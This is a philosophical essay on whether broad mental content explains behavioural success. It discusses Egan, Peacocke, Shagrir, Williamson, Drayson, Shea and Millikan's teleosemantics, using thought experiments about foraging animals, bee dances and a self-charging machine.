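The remaining dispute is whether a computational state is the state it is because of its content. In 1992, Egan proposed explaining success by adding assumptions about the normal environment to a computational theory. Peacocke replied in 1994 that this might explain how the organism interacts with its environment, but that he wanted an explanation of the organism's "being in states whose individuation involves relations to the environment", where "individuation" means what makes a state the kind of state it is. In Anna's case, the formal theory and the apple's position might explain why her hand met the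 apple, but not why she was in a state about the apple's position.

Egan (1999) responds that everyday thought classifies mental states by their content, but scientists don't have to keep that classification. Nobody expects chemists to keep the categories people used before chemistry. Following Chomsky, she calls the demand that psychologists keep everyday categories "methodological dualism", the idea that we should study the mind differently from the rest of nature. She also finds it odd to insist that only states with content can explain states with content, since anyone who hopes to fit the mind into nature should want to explain content by something more basic.

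Egan's appeal to chemistry is the weaker of these responses. If psychologists stopped classifying Anna's state by what it is about, they would be dropping Peacocke's question instead of answering it. Egan can't easily drop it, because she thinks that everyday questions about what people see set the task of a theory of vision. Her point about explaining content by something more basic is stronger, because it challenges the principle that relational facts need relational explainers, and ordinary life provides counterexamples.

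Sunburn is a state whose individuation involves a relation to the environment, because a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. If Anna fell asleep on a sunbed, she could get a burn that matched a sunburn cell for cell without being one. Yet it is easy to explain why someone has a sunburn. Suppose Anna lay in the garden for two hours at midday in June, the sun's ultraviolet light damaged cells in her skin, and the blood vessels under it widened. We have to mention the sun in this explanation, but she could have got every skin state we mention from a sunbed. So we can explain her sunburn without finding a kind of cell damage that only the sun can cause.

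Peacocke could object that content is unlike sunburn. A burn is a sunburn only because of what caused it on that occasion, but a state can represent a distance of 1 m even when an object 2 m away caused it, as happens to the newcomer in the light-bending medium. So the object in front of someone isn't enough to explain why they are in a state that represents 1 m. But this is a reason to include more of the surroundings or the person's history in the explanation, such as what usually caused the state in the past, and not a reason to think that the earlier states in the explanation must themselves have content.

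Counterfactuals about Anna's reach do not settle the matter in Peacocke's favor either. Egan says her strategy is to separate the influences on a system and specify each one independently, as physicists do for an object on a sloping surface or a leaf falling in a windstorm. If the apple had been further to the left, light from it would have landed elsewhere on Anna's retinas, her visual system would have been in a different formal state, and her arm would have moved differently. Together with the layout of the table, this implies that her hand would have gone to the apple's new position. Egan claims that her approach has the advantage of letting us see how a system would have behaved if its relations to the world had been different.

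### The visex and the audex

Egan's argument against Peacocke shows at most that psychologists may classify computational states narrowly. To argue that they should, she borrows an example that the philosopher Martin Davies used in 1991 to argue against individualism. One component of the visual system, the visex, computes the depth of a scene from the differences between the two eyes' images. Some other creature, real or imaginary, has a physically identical component in its auditory system, the audex, which computes some property of sounds.

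If a surgeon swapped the two components, neither creature would behave any differently and nothing else inside them would change, because the components are physically identical. Egan concludes that the visex and the audex are the same computational mechanism, even though one represents depth and the other represents sound. This goes further than individualism, which requires only that the world outside the creature make no difference to what computation a component performs. Egan thinks that the rest of the creature makes no difference either, and that relative to the component the surrounding body is "just so much environment".

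Egan's critics Keith Butler and Lawrence Shapiro thought this consequence absurd, because it implies that the states in a theory of vision are not essentially visual. Egan accepts the consequence. For her, a state is visual only in that the theorist assigns it a visual content, given the environment the creature actually lives in.

She also thinks that something like the visex and audex really exists. In Marr's theory, the first stage of vision passes the image through a filter that smooths it and picks out places where the brightness changes abruptly. For example, the second part can work on a row of six brightness values, 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, by adding the two neighbors of each of the four middle values and subtracting twice the value itself. The results are 0, 40, −40 and 0, and the switch from positive to negative marks where the brightness jumps. If the same six numbers were the loudness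 of a sound at successive moments, the same arithmetic would mark when it got louder. Egan thinks every sense probably has a device of this kind.

Marr called the places where the sign switches zero-crossings. According to Egan, Marr's treatment of them shows that theorists choose contents to suit their explanations. When a structure in the visual system reliably varies with something in the world, such as the slant of a surface, Marr says that it represents that thing. What he calls edges may come from a change in depth, slant, lighting or reflectance, so he says that they represent a change in one or another of these. Individual zero-crossings don't correspond neatly to anything outside the viewer, and some are side effects of how the image forms, so Marr says only that they represent abrupt changes in the image. This content is narrow, and Egan calls it Marr's "content of last resort".

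Egan argues that classifying states narrowly allows a theory to cover more cases. A description of the filter that doesn't mention light applies to both eyes and ears, whereas one that includes what the filter's states represent would need a separate version for each. Similarly, if we discovered creatures on a distant planet that behaved just as we do, scientists would naturally look for inner states we shared with them, and would have to ignore the differences between our surroundings to find them. Egan doesn't think that generality outweighs everything else, but she thinks that if two theories are otherwise equally good, we should prefer the one with the narrower classification.

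One can question this argument by asking whether we can tell what a device computes before we know what its states represent. In *Content, Computation and Externalism*, which shares its title with Peacocke's paper, Shagrir describes a device with two electronic gates. Both gates receive the same two inputs, each between 0 and 10 volts, and each gives an output in the same range. Suppose that inputs of 3 and 8 volts make the first gate emit 4 volts and the second emit 8. If we count anything over 5 volts as a 1 and anything less as a 0, the inputs are 0 and 1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. On this reading the device adds, since 0 plus 1 is 1, or 01 in binary, and the gates also give the right sum for every other pair of digits. But if we put the line at 2.5 volts, the inputs are 1 and 1 and so are the outputs, whereas an adder would give 10, the binary for 2. On this reading, each gate gives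 a 1 whenever at least one of its inputs is a 1.

Both patterns exist in the voltages, so the voltages alone don't determine which one is the device's computation. Shagrir argues that the device's task determines this, and that we describe tasks in terms of content, for instance as adding numbers. If the device's task is to add, then the line belongs at 5 volts. Similarly, the visex and the audex in the brain might be physically identical but count as different computational mechanisms if seeing depended on one pattern in their activity and hearing on another.

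This is a problem for Egan, because it makes formal classification depend on content in some cases. Shagrir notes in the more recent *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that Egan has yet to say how she would deal with such cases. But these cases don't give Peacocke all he wants. Shagrir thinks that only formal features of content matter, such as whether all the things that cause a low voltage belong to one class. On this view, replacing a class of green things with a class of round things would not change the computation. If seeing and hearing relied on the same pattern, Shagrir would agree with Egan that the visex and the audex perform the same computation.

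Peacocke also disputes Egan's claim to generality, arguing in the 1999 paper that content-involving explanations have the generality characteristic of psychology and that purely formal ones lack it. They can both be right, because "general" can mean different things. Drayson, in *Extended minds and prime mental conditions*, defines an explanation as general if what it explains rarely happens without the condition it cites. If we ask why a man has food poisoning, "his chicken was undercooked" is a better answer than one that also lists the beans, beets, bacon and cider he had with it, because he would have been ill whatever he had with the chicken.

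Drayson uses this measure to interpret an example from the British philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which a burglar spends all night ransacking a house despite the risk of being caught. Williamson thinks the best explanation is that the burglar knew there was a diamond inside. A burglar who merely believed it might have changed his mind and left. Knowing requires that there really is a diamond, so a state that depends partly on the world explains more here than a purely internal one. Williamson's example is about knowledge, not content, but we can apply the same measure to Anna.

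Suppose Anna's brother is sitting opposite her and also reaches for the apple. It is on her right and his left, so their visual systems are in different formal states and their arms move differently. "They both saw where the apple was" explains both reaches. This explanation groups Anna with her brother but not with her duplicate, who is reaching for another apple in another town. Egan's classification does the reverse. It is more general as an explanation of how Anna's arm came to move as it did, while Peacocke's is more general as an explanation of why people's hands end up on that apple.

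## Whether internal states plus surroundings explain success as well

Egan and Peacocke agree that explaining why Anna's hand met the apple requires mentioning the apple. An individualist can accept this but object that if every success, including Anna's, follows from a formal description of the agent's inner states and a separate description of her surroundings, then explaining success requires facts about the world but not broad content.

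An explanation that combines internal states with surroundings is called factorized, and Shea's view implies that one always exists. He holds that contents have real vehicles, and vehicles act on one another through their physical properties. He illustrates this with Moniac, a machine that models the flow of money through the British economy with water in tanks. The water levels represent quantities such as national income, imports and tax, but they affect each other only through the physics of water and the plumbing, so an engineer could predict all of them without knowing that the water stood for money.

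The objection is about practical success, such as a rat eating a pellet or Anna picking up an apple, which can happen whether or not anything is represented. It doesn't extend to accuracy, because any explanation of accuracy has to mention content somewhere.

### The rifle and the magnetic bacterium

In some cases content adds nothing to an explanation. Shea borrows an example from the philosopher William Ramsey in which a person pulls a rifle's trigger, the trigger releases the firing pin, and the pin sets off the charge that drives out the bullet. A theory that traced content to design might imply that the pin's movement represents that someone has pulled the trigger. We could then explain the shot by saying that the pin represented the pull correctly, but this only relabels one step in the causal sequence. If a worn part let the pin slip and the rifle went off by itself, we could call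 that a misrepresentation, but the label wouldn't help a gunsmith understand the fault.

Some bacteria contain small magnets that line up their bodies with the Earth's magnetic field, so that they swim toward water without oxygen. Philosophers have often treated this as a simple case of representation, but Shea doesn't, because we can fully explain how the field aligns the bacterium and so sets its direction of travel without mentioning content. Even dead bacteria turn with a magnetic field. Evolution has given the bacterium the function of swimming toward oxygen-free water, so a system can have a function even when we can explain its success just as well without content.

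A defender of broad content needs a case where the two kinds of explanation come apart.

### Two codes for the same food

Suppose a species of animal comes in two equally common designs. On each trial an animal stands at a junction, with food equally likely to be on the left or the right. In design 1, a smell of food from the left puts the animal in inner state A, which makes it turn left, and a smell from the right puts it in inner state B, which makes it turn right. In design 2, a smell from the right produces A, which makes the animal turn right, and a smell from the left produces B, which makes it turn left. The smell comes from the side where the food is, except on one trial in ten, when a draft carries it to the other side.

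Suppose we watch 1,000 trials, half with each design. The food is on the left in 500 of them, with the results below. The results of the other 500 are a mirror image.

| Design | State | Trials | Turn | Gets the food? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 225 | left | yes |
| 1 | B | 25 | right | no |
| 2 | B | 225 | left | yes |
| 2 | A | 25 | right | no |

The animals get the food on 450 of the 500 trials, or 90%. When an animal is in state A and the food is on the left, it succeeds on 225 of 250 trials, which is also 90%. Knowing only the animal's state and the food's location therefore doesn't improve the prediction of success.

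Content seems to explain success much better. Let A represent that the food is on the left in design 1 and on the right in design 2. This fits both what usually causes A and what A makes the animal do. Then every animal that represents the food's location correctly gets the food, and none that misrepresents it does.

The comparison is unfair because A has different contents in the two designs, so calling an animal's state correct already relies on its design. The individualist may use the design too, since it consists of how the animal's nose connects to A and B and how A and B connect to its legs, all of which is inside the animal. If an animal of design 1 is in state A, it turns left, and if the food is on the left, it gets the food. Design, state and the food's location together determine the outcome of every trial, without any mention of content.

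So the individualist can explain any one success, but explaining why the animals succeed 90% of the time also takes a correlation between their states and the food's location. Half of the animals have each design, each animal is in state A half of the time, and the food is on the left half of the time, but these facts are compatible with any success rate from 0% to 100%. If the animals had no sense of smell and went into A or B at random, they would find the food on half of the trials. If a steady wind always carried the smell to the wrong side, they would never find it. The actual rate is 90% because, within each design, the animal's state corresponds to the food's location on nine trials in ten. This correlation is a relation between the animals and the food, so we can't find it by examining either alone. It also disappears if we ignore design, because among all the animals in state A,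 the food is on the left exactly half of the time.

The individualist can also explain the correlation. Because of the drafts, the smell comes from the food's side on nine trials in ten. Because of how its nose works, an animal of design 1 goes into state A whenever the smell comes from the left. Together these facts imply that A and food on the left go together nine times in ten. This is a good explanation, but it explains the animals' reliability through a relation between their states and the world. The individualist doesn't appeal to content, but still classifies the states, at least in passing, by what they correlate with.

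Someone who cites this correlation hasn't yet cited content. A state is correct or mistaken on a given occasion, but the correlation between A and the food comes in degrees and describes the trials in general, so it holds even on trials when the animal goes hungry. A correlation can also contribute nothing to success. If the animal's ears also twitched whenever it smelled food on the left, but the twitch affected nothing else, the twitch would correlate with the food as reliably as A does without helping the animal find it. To get from correlation to content, we need to add that the system uses the correlation, and to say which condition in the world makes the state correct. Shea calls a relation that a system can use in this way an "exploitable relation", a term he takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith.

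### Composite and prime conditions

Williamson (2000) seems to rule out altogether any explanation that splits into internal states and surroundings. In the chapter *A State of Mind*, he argues that knowing something is a single mental state that we can't break down into an inner state plus a fact about the world. The book containing the chapter, *Knowledge and Its Limits*, also gives a general test for conditions that can't be broken down.

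*Williamson's proof of the primeness of mental states* (2004), a set of lecture notes, sets out the test. A narrow condition is one that internal duplicates always share. An environmental condition depends only on the surroundings, regardless of who is there. A composite condition is the conjunction of a narrow condition and an environmental one, such as being in state A while it is raining. A prime condition is one that isn't composite.

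To test whether a condition is composite or prime, we take two cases in which it holds and build a third, with the inner state from the first and the surroundings from the second. If the condition is composite, it has a narrow half, which depends only on the inner state, and an environmental half, which depends only on the surroundings. The third case would then have both halves, so the condition would hold there too. If it doesn't, the condition is prime. *Is Knowledge Composite or Prime?* (2006), a short post on the test, points out that one failed recombination is enough. We don't need to know in advance what the two halves might be.

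We can apply this to correctness in the two-design example. One animal of design 1 is in state A with the food on the left, and another is in state B with the food on the right. Both states are correct. The recombined animal is in state A with the food on the right, so its state is mistaken. Being correct is therefore a prime condition, and by the same reasoning, so is getting the food.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because a condition can be prime even though each case of it can be explained by an inner part and an outer part. My key opens my front door and your key opens yours, but my key doesn't open your door, so fitting the lock is also a prime condition. Yet a locksmith can explain completely why my key fits my lock by describing the cuts in the key and the pins in the lock. The lecture notes raise the possibility, on the internalist's behalf, that different instances of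 a broad state might divide into inner and outer parts in different ways. The successful trials in the two-design example do this, since they come in four varieties, each with a different combination of design, state and place.

The test gives a different result if we hold the content fixed. Williamson says that believing truly that it is raining combines a mental state, the belief, with a non-mental condition, the rain. Similarly, a viewer correctly represents an object as 2 m away if the viewer's state represents 2 m and the object is 2 m away. This condition is composite if the content is narrow. But suppose Burge is right about the light-bending medium. When an object is 2 m away, a disparity of 0.55 mm produces the state of a viewer in air, and a disparity of 1.1 mm produces the state of a native of the medium. If we put a native in the inner state of the viewer in air, perhaps with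 lenses, and leave the object 2 m away, the native is mistaken, because that state represents 4 m for natives. Correctly representing an object as 2 m away is therefore prime.

But only someone who already accepts Burge's account of the native will agree that the state represents 4 m. Francescotti's psychologists, who think that the brain alone determines content, would say that it represents 2 m and is correct. So the test gives no independent support to broad content. Correctness in general is trivially prime, but whether a particular kind of correct representation is prime depends on whether content is broad, which is the point in dispute.

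### The burglar's persistence

In addition to the test, Williamson argues that prime conditions give better explanations, using the example of a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house. Drayson goes through the replies an individualist could make. The simplest is that the burglar believed there was a diamond in the house and the belief happened to be true. As the philosopher Stephen Stich put it in 1978, "what knowledge adds to belief is psychologically irrelevant".

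Williamson replies that a true belief may rest on a false one. Suppose the burglar believes that the diamond is in the house only because he thinks it is under the bed, when it is in a cupboard. He looks under the bed, finds nothing, and may well conclude that there is no diamond. If he knows that there is a diamond in the house, he is less likely to give up. His knowledge when he arrives therefore helps to predict whether he will still be searching hours later, after many chances to find something he didn't expect.

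The individualist can then give up on finding separate inner and outer halves and offer a complete physical description of the burglar and everything around him. This would predict his behavior as well as knowledge does. Williamson answers that it would include many details that made no difference, and that "their inclusion is a defect in the explanation". Drayson's examples of such details are the way the diamond bends light and the neurons that control the small movements of the burglar's eyes.

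We can apply Drayson's measure of generality to the two-design example by calculating how often animals succeed without the condition that an explanation cites. Suppose we explain one animal's success by saying that it was of design 1, in state A, with the food on the left. Animals that don't fit this description still succeed about 87% of the time. If we instead say that the animal represented the food's place correctly, the success rate of animals that didn't is 0%. Both conditions guarantee success, but correct representation is far more general.

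An individualist could match this by listing all four successful combinations of design, state and place. Animals that fit none of the four never succeed, so the list is as general as correct representation. But the list doesn't explain why these four combinations belong together. One answer is that in each, the animal's state makes it turn toward the side with the food, which is close to saying that the animal succeeds because it succeeds. A better answer is that in each, the animal is in the state that usually occurs when food is on that side. This explains both what the four have in common and why success is common, but it appeals again to the relation between the state and the world.

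The burglar example is open to doubt. McGlynn (2008) imagines a burglar who believes that there is a diamond in the house. His belief is confident and true and doesn't rest on any false premise, but it is "unsafe", meaning that it could easily have been false, so he doesn't know that there is one. He differs from a burglar who does know only in what might have happened, and McGlynn can't see how that could make him leave earlier than the other. If McGlynn is right, a burglar keeps searching because he has no false belief that the search will expose, and knowledge is only one way to meet that condition.

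This weakens the case for knowledge more than the case for broad states. Whether a search will expose a false belief depends on both the belief and the house, so persistence still has a broad explanation. Drayson also mentions two general criticisms of Williamson. Stephen Yablo suggests that an explanation can be too general to really explain anything, and Bernard Molyneux argues that a loss in one explanatory virtue may bring a gain in another. Molyneux's point applies to the animals, because the description that cites design 1 and state A is less general, but we also learn from it how the animal did it.

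*The internal and external components of cognition* (2006) concludes that philosophers who accept Williamson's arguments can still analyze cognition as a suitable connection between internal and external components. The individualist reached the same position about the animals' 90% success rate.

### Program explanation

Two explanations of the same event need not compete. In 1988 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit distinguished between process explanations, which cite the properties that cause the event, and program explanations, which cite a property that ensures some suitable cause will be present. Shea gives the example of a square peg that won't go into a round hole with the same area. If the peg's sides are 10 mm long, the hole is about 11.3 mm across, but the peg is about 14.1 mm from corner to corner, so it sticks. A process explanation would cite the particular bits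 of wood that press against the rim. If we turned the peg a little, different bits of wood would press against it, but the peg would still stick because it is square.

Jackson and Pettit drew the distinction to show how broad content could help explain behavior even if it doesn't cause it. In the two-design example, the program explanation of an animal's success is that it represented the food's place correctly. Four different processes could have led to the food, and this explanation covers them all without identifying which one occurred. The factorized explanation of a single trial describes the process that did occur. On this view both explanations are true, and which one we want depends on whether we are asking how this animal got its food or why animals like it usually do.

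Correct representation guarantees success only if the animal acts on it suitably. In a third design, a smell from the left produces A, and A causes a right turn. If A's usual cause determines its content, this animal represents the food's location correctly on 90% of trials but never gets the food on those trials. So when we say that an animal succeeded because its state was correct, we assume that its behavior suits what the state represents. The explanation isn't trivial, because an animal can represent its surroundings correctly and still fail.

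Shea thinks it would be hasty to concede that content doesn't really cause anything. If content isn't a cause because the real causes are patterns of neural activity, then neural activity isn't a cause either, because the real causes are chemical and electrical processes. The same argument applies at each level down to fundamental physics, where there are arguably no causes at all. Shea suggests that there may instead be real causes at several levels. To explain success, we don't have to decide whether content is a cause, because a program explanation is informative either way.

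### What a chain of causes leaves out

Shea's own answer to the factorized explanation relies on what he calls bridging, in which one inner state may have many sensory causes and lead to many movements while its relation to something further away stays the same. Suppose that animals of design 1 can smell, see or hear food on the left, that each of these produces A, and that an animal in state A will walk, climb or swim to the left, depending on the terrain. This gives nine chains from food to feeding. A factorized explanation describes each chain separately, whereas an explanation that mentions content describes a single pattern, in which the animal represents that the food is on the left and goes there.

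One of Shea's real examples is a monkey that learns to choose whichever of two buckets contains more objects. The activity of cells in its parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain, varies with the number of objects, whether the monkey sees or hears them. The monkey reaches for the fuller bucket with different movements on different occasions. Another example is a rat that can reach food from different starting places by different routes. Shea says that looking only at its limb movements would be like watching the thumbs of a teenager playing a phone game without seeing the screen. The thumbs seem to move at random, and we can find the pattern only by looking at what happens to the character in the game.

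There is no bridging in the rifle or the bacterium, so Shea denies that they have representations. The same goes for the animals in the original two-design example, where each state had one kind of input and one kind of movement. Content helped us describe the two designs together, but for an animal of design 1 alone, saying that A represents food on the left added no more than saying that a firing pin represents a finger. The example shows that correctness can sort successes from failures, but we need bridging to show that content adds anything to the explanation of a single animal's behavior.

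Shea also claims that knowing what each state represents allows us to predict which mistakes will lead to others and what they will be about. He describes a system that registers the color and motion of small patches and combines them to work out which way a surface is moving. If it misrepresents the color of a patch, it is likely to get the surface's movement wrong as well. If processing runs in only one direction, a mistake about the surface won't lead it to misrepresent the patches. But an individualist who knew how the vehicles affect one another could predict the same chain of faulty states, and would need content only to describe them as mistakes about color and motion.

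Shea also considers someone who accepts all his facts about correlation and function but refuses to talk about representation. If this person cites correlations and functions one by one, Shea replies that the explanation becomes needlessly complicated and misses that they regularly occur together. If the person accepts that they form a natural cluster and explains behavior with the whole cluster, Shea thinks the only remaining disagreement is over the word "representation".

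### Egan's objection that content is a heuristic

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, rejects this reply. She agrees that a factorized explanation that lists separate chains would miss the pattern. But she holds that we can describe the pattern as a correlation between an inner structure and a state of the world, and that saying the structure represents that state adds nothing essential. On her view, the vehicles and correlations are real and the explanation needs them, but content is a convenient shorthand for some of these facts. She had already treated content as a gloss on computational theories, and here she extends the idea to Shea's account of how animals succeed.

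Egan also argues that Shea's facts don't determine what a state represents without help from the theorist. A frog has cells that fire when a fly goes past, and it then snaps its tongue at the fly. In the frog's normal surroundings, the cells' firing correlates with flies, with small dark moving things and with nutritious flying objects. If someone flicks a bit of black plastic past the frog, the firing is correct if it represents small dark moving things, but not if it represents flies or nutritious objects. Shea chooses the correlation that explains the frog's success without relying on any of the others. An explanation that uses small dark things has to add that they are usually nutritious, and one that uses nutritious things doesn't. Egan replies that the frog exploits all of these correlations equally, and that only theorists care which explanation is shorter.

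The draft in the two-design example creates the same problem. In design 1, A goes along with a smell from the left on every trial and with food on the left on nine trials in ten. If A represents the smell, it is always correct, even when the animal doesn't eat. The animal would then succeed on only 90% of the trials where it represents correctly, and we would have to cite the draft to explain the failures. If A represents the food, it is correct on exactly the trials when the animal eats.

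This suggests a reply to Egan, because the two candidates differ in more than the length of the explanations they give. Once we know whether the food is on the left, learning where the smell came from doesn't change the chance that an animal in state A will eat. But once we know where the smell came from, learning where the food is changes that chance from 90% to either 100% or 0%. This difference is a fact about the trials and doesn't depend on whether theorists prefer short explanations.

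Egan could answer that it matters only because we asked about eating. If we ask why the animal turned left, the smell explains the turn better, since animals of design 1 always turn toward the smell but turn toward the food only 90% of the time. She makes a similar point about toads. The philosopher Karen Neander says that certain cells in a toad's brain represent a moving wormlike stimulus, because that is what they respond to, whether or not it is food. Egan thinks this is a convenient way to describe how the cells respond, and that a scientist could describe it more directly in causal terms. So the content we assign may depend on what we want to explain.

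Shea has to argue in his defense that the animal's history determines what there is to explain. He thinks a state's content depends on the animal's task functions, which are outcomes that a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilized. If these animals have their wiring because it led their ancestors to food, then the wiring is for getting food, regardless of what a theorist wants to explain.

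Some indeterminacy would remain. If every nutritious flying thing in a pond is a fly and every fly is nutritious, we could not tell from success rates whether the frog's cells represent flies or nutritious flying things. But these two contents would be correct on the same occasions in that pond, so they would explain the frog's successes and failures there equally well. The indeterminacy is therefore a problem for a theory meant to give every state exactly one content, but not for someone who only wants to explain why frogs get fed.

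Egan and Shea therefore agree that reliable success depends on a relation between inner states and the world, and that a list of separate causal chains would leave this relation out. They disagree about the trials where the draft misleads the animal. Shea holds that the animal's state is mistaken. Egan holds that the state has merely occurred without what usually accompanies it, and that calling this a mistake applies a standard of correctness the scientist doesn't need.

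## Teleosemantics and the standard of success

An animal misled by the draft at the junction turns the wrong way and goes hungry. It also stirs the air, wears down its claws and warms its muscles. To answer Egan, a defender of broad content has to explain why going hungry is a failure and the other results are not. Teleosemanticists appeal to the animal's evolutionary history. Animals of this kind have their wiring because turning toward food fed their ancestors, whereas stirring the air did not help the wiring persist. Teleosemanticists then use this standard of success to work out what the animal's states represent.

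### Proper functions and the bee dance

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed an influential version of the theory in a 1984 book. Her main concept is the proper function, which is roughly an effect that earlier things of a kind had and that explains why the kind still exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, so hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped. The noise didn't contribute to this, so pumping is a proper function of the heart and thumping is a side effect.

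Millikan defines a thing's function by its history, not by what it can do now. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say that it malfunctions. Millikan (1995) argues that misrepresentation is likewise best understood as a kind of malfunction. A thing can also have a function that it rarely performs. Nearly all sperm die without fertilizing an egg, but fertilizing one is still their function.

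The standard example of content on this theory is the honeybee's dance. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances on the vertical comb, and the angle between the dance and the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the sun. Suppose the sun is due south and a bee dances at 42.5 degrees to the right of vertical, in a way that indicates a distance of 250 m. The bees that follow the dance will fly 250 m, roughly southwest. If the nectar is there, they will find it. If the dance is off by 10 degrees, they will arrive about 44 m from the flowers.

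Millikan distinguishes the producer of a sign, here the dancing bee, from its consumer, here the bees that follow the dance. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes them as two systems that evolved together. The consumers respond to this dance by flying southwest, and the function of that response is to reach nectar. To explain how such flights fed hives in the past, we have to mention that there was nectar where the bees went. So the dance represents that there is nectar 250 m to the southwest. Its content is the condition under which the consumers' response performs its function, and the dance is mistaken if that condition doesn't hold.

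The flights also needed air, but the dance doesn't represent air. Bees need air whichever dance they follow, whereas where the nectar has to be depends on the angle of the dance. The rule that connects angles to places also gives content to dances that no bee has performed before, an observation Shea credits to Millikan. Perhaps no bee has ever danced at exactly 42.5 degrees, but selection favored bees that followed the general rule, so the new dance has the function of sending bees off at 42.5 degrees to the sun.

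David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the theory to vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They respond to the leopard call by running up trees, to the eagle call by looking up, and to the snake call by looking down. The eagle call represents an eagle because looking up is the right response to an eagle, even if clouds and low-flying airplanes often set off the call. In general, if a consumer responds to a state R with behavior B, whose purpose is to achieve an end E, then R represents whatever condition ensures that B achieves E. The relevant end is the most immediate one. A desire for water has fulfilled its purpose once the water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach can't absorb it, so the state that guides a thirsty animal to a stream represents water and not survival. Critics of this definition object that truth can't explain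 success if truth is defined in terms of success.

Fred Dretske based his version of teleosemantics on learning. In his example, a rat learns to follow white walls to treats. The rat has a brain state that normally occurs when the walls are white, but at first this state doesn't affect where the rat goes. As the rat learns, the state comes to control its movements because it correlates with white walls. The state then has the function of indicating white walls, so it misrepresents the walls if it occurs when they are gray. Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, compares this with a temperature detector, which acquires the function of indicating temperature when someone builds it into a thermostat. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, treat learning as a form of selection. When food follows a rat's lever presses,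 its tendency to press the lever "proliferates" in the sense that it becomes more likely than other tendencies.

### Task functions

A definition of function that relies only on history can count too many effects as functions. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed that something has the function of doing F if it is there because it does F. But suppose a leaking gas hose poisons everyone who comes close enough to fix it. The hose is still there because it poisons people, but that isn't its function. Shea therefore counts an outcome as stabilized only if it persists because of natural selection, learning from feedback, or its contribution to an individual organism's survival.

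Shea adds a robustness requirement. A system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to a range of inputs and under a range of conditions that could have prevented it. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder meets this requirement, since it can approach from different places, recover its balance in the wind and get past a collar meant to stop it. A ball that constantly shakes itself will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but it doesn't meet the requirement, because it shakes in the same way whatever its circumstances.

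A task function is an outcome that is stabilized and robust. Shea also allows robust outcomes that someone designed a system to produce. But the designer's intentions already have content, so these cases don't help explain where content comes from in the first place.

Experiments on reaching show how stabilization and robustness work together. When researchers secretly moved a target during a participant's rapid eye movement, the participant's hand still landed on it. In other experiments, participants wore prism goggles that shifted everything they saw by 15 degrees. At first they missed by nearly that much, but with practice they learned to hit the target again. When they took the goggles off, they missed in the opposite direction. Corrections during each reach make touching the target robust, and feedback from earlier reaches keeps those corrections suited to the task.

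Shea gives the mountain chickadee's habit of returning to food it has hidden as an example of a task function that all three processes have stabilized. Finding the food has kept the individual bird alive and reinforced its habit of going back, and natural selection has favored chickadees that can do this. But the processes sometimes set different standards. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of the reward centers in its brain succeeds by the standard of learning, although the stimulation doesn't help it survive or reproduce. Males of some small Australian marsupials put so much effort into one mating season that they greatly increase their risk of dying, which is a success only by the standard of selection. So on this theory, we have to say which process set the standard when we call an outcome a success or a failure.

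Other philosophers define an animal's functions by what would benefit it from now on. Shea objects that almost any behavior could benefit an animal in some circumstances, and that a future benefit can't explain its present behavior. His own definition has an awkward consequence in a thought experiment where lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles two monkeys. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right, so it misses a grape 50 cm away by 13 cm. Shea says that at first neither is succeeding or failing. Once the first has eaten some grapes, its reaching has helped keep it alive and feedback has reinforced it, and from then on a miss is a failure.

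It is strange to say that a newly formed swamp monkey with a grape in its mouth hasn't succeeded at anything, but past success at getting grapes doesn't explain why it reaches as it does, because its body is an accident. Shea's view is also easier to accept than the usual form of teleosemantics, on which the swamp monkey would represent nothing even after a long life, because it has no evolutionary history. Content is broad on either view, since an ordinary monkey could be internally identical to the newly formed swamp monkey and have states with content, while the swamp monkey has none.

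### How a task function gives states their content

Task functions determine what a system succeeds or fails at. To assign contents to its states, we also need to know how it succeeds, which for Shea means finding exploitable relations between its inner states and the world.

One such relation is correlation. A state carries correlational information about a condition if the condition is more or less likely when the state occurs than it is overall. For example, state A in an animal of design 1 carries correlational information about whether food is on the left. The correlation must also hold for the same reason in every case where the animal relies on it. Suppose a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria, and someone who has learned this avoids everything of that shade, including some leaves. If the leaves are poisonous for an unrelated reason, avoiding them protects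 the person only by luck.

Shea calls the other relation structural correspondence, in which a relation among inner states matches a relation among things in the world. The place cells in a rat's hippocampus sometimes fire in sequence when the rat isn't moving, and cells for nearby places tend to fire together. Suppose a rat at a junction runs through a sequence of four cells for one route to the food and seven for another, and takes the route with the shorter sequence. This will usually be the shorter route, because cells that are close in the sequence correspond to places that are close in the maze. In a reply to the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, Shea contrasts this with a rat that has only a stored list of which places connect to which. That rat could find its way too, but it wouldn't be using a match between the order of firing and the layout of the maze. He accepts that researchers haven't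 yet shown conclusively that rats use these sequences to choose their routes.

An inner state correlates with many things, and Shea decides which of them it represents by asking which correlation explains how the task function became stabilized or robust. He illustrates this with a simple machine that moves along a workbench and stops at a charging point. Activity in one component varies with the machine's position. Activity in another varies at random until the machine finds the charger, then stays fixed at a level that corresponds to the charger's location. The machine subtracts the first from the second and uses the result to drive its wheels. If it is 30 cm along the bench and the charger is at 80 cm, the difference is 50, so it moves forward until it reaches 80 cm, where the difference is zero and it stops.

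Reaching the charger has kept the machine running, and it reaches the charger because one component corresponds to its own position and the other to the charger's. Those positions are therefore the two components' contents. If a fault makes the reading of its own position 10 cm too high, the machine will stop at 70 cm and its battery will run down. We can explain this failure by saying that the machine misrepresented where it was.

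If there is a lamp at one end of the bench, the first component also correlates with the brightness around the machine. But brightness explains how the machine reaches the charger only if we add that brightness varies with position, so Shea rules it out as the content for the same reason he rules out small dark things in the frog's case. His rule doesn't always pick out a single content. The second component correlates equally well with the location of a charger and the location of something worth reaching. These are always the same place for the machine, so Shea leaves the content indeterminate between them.

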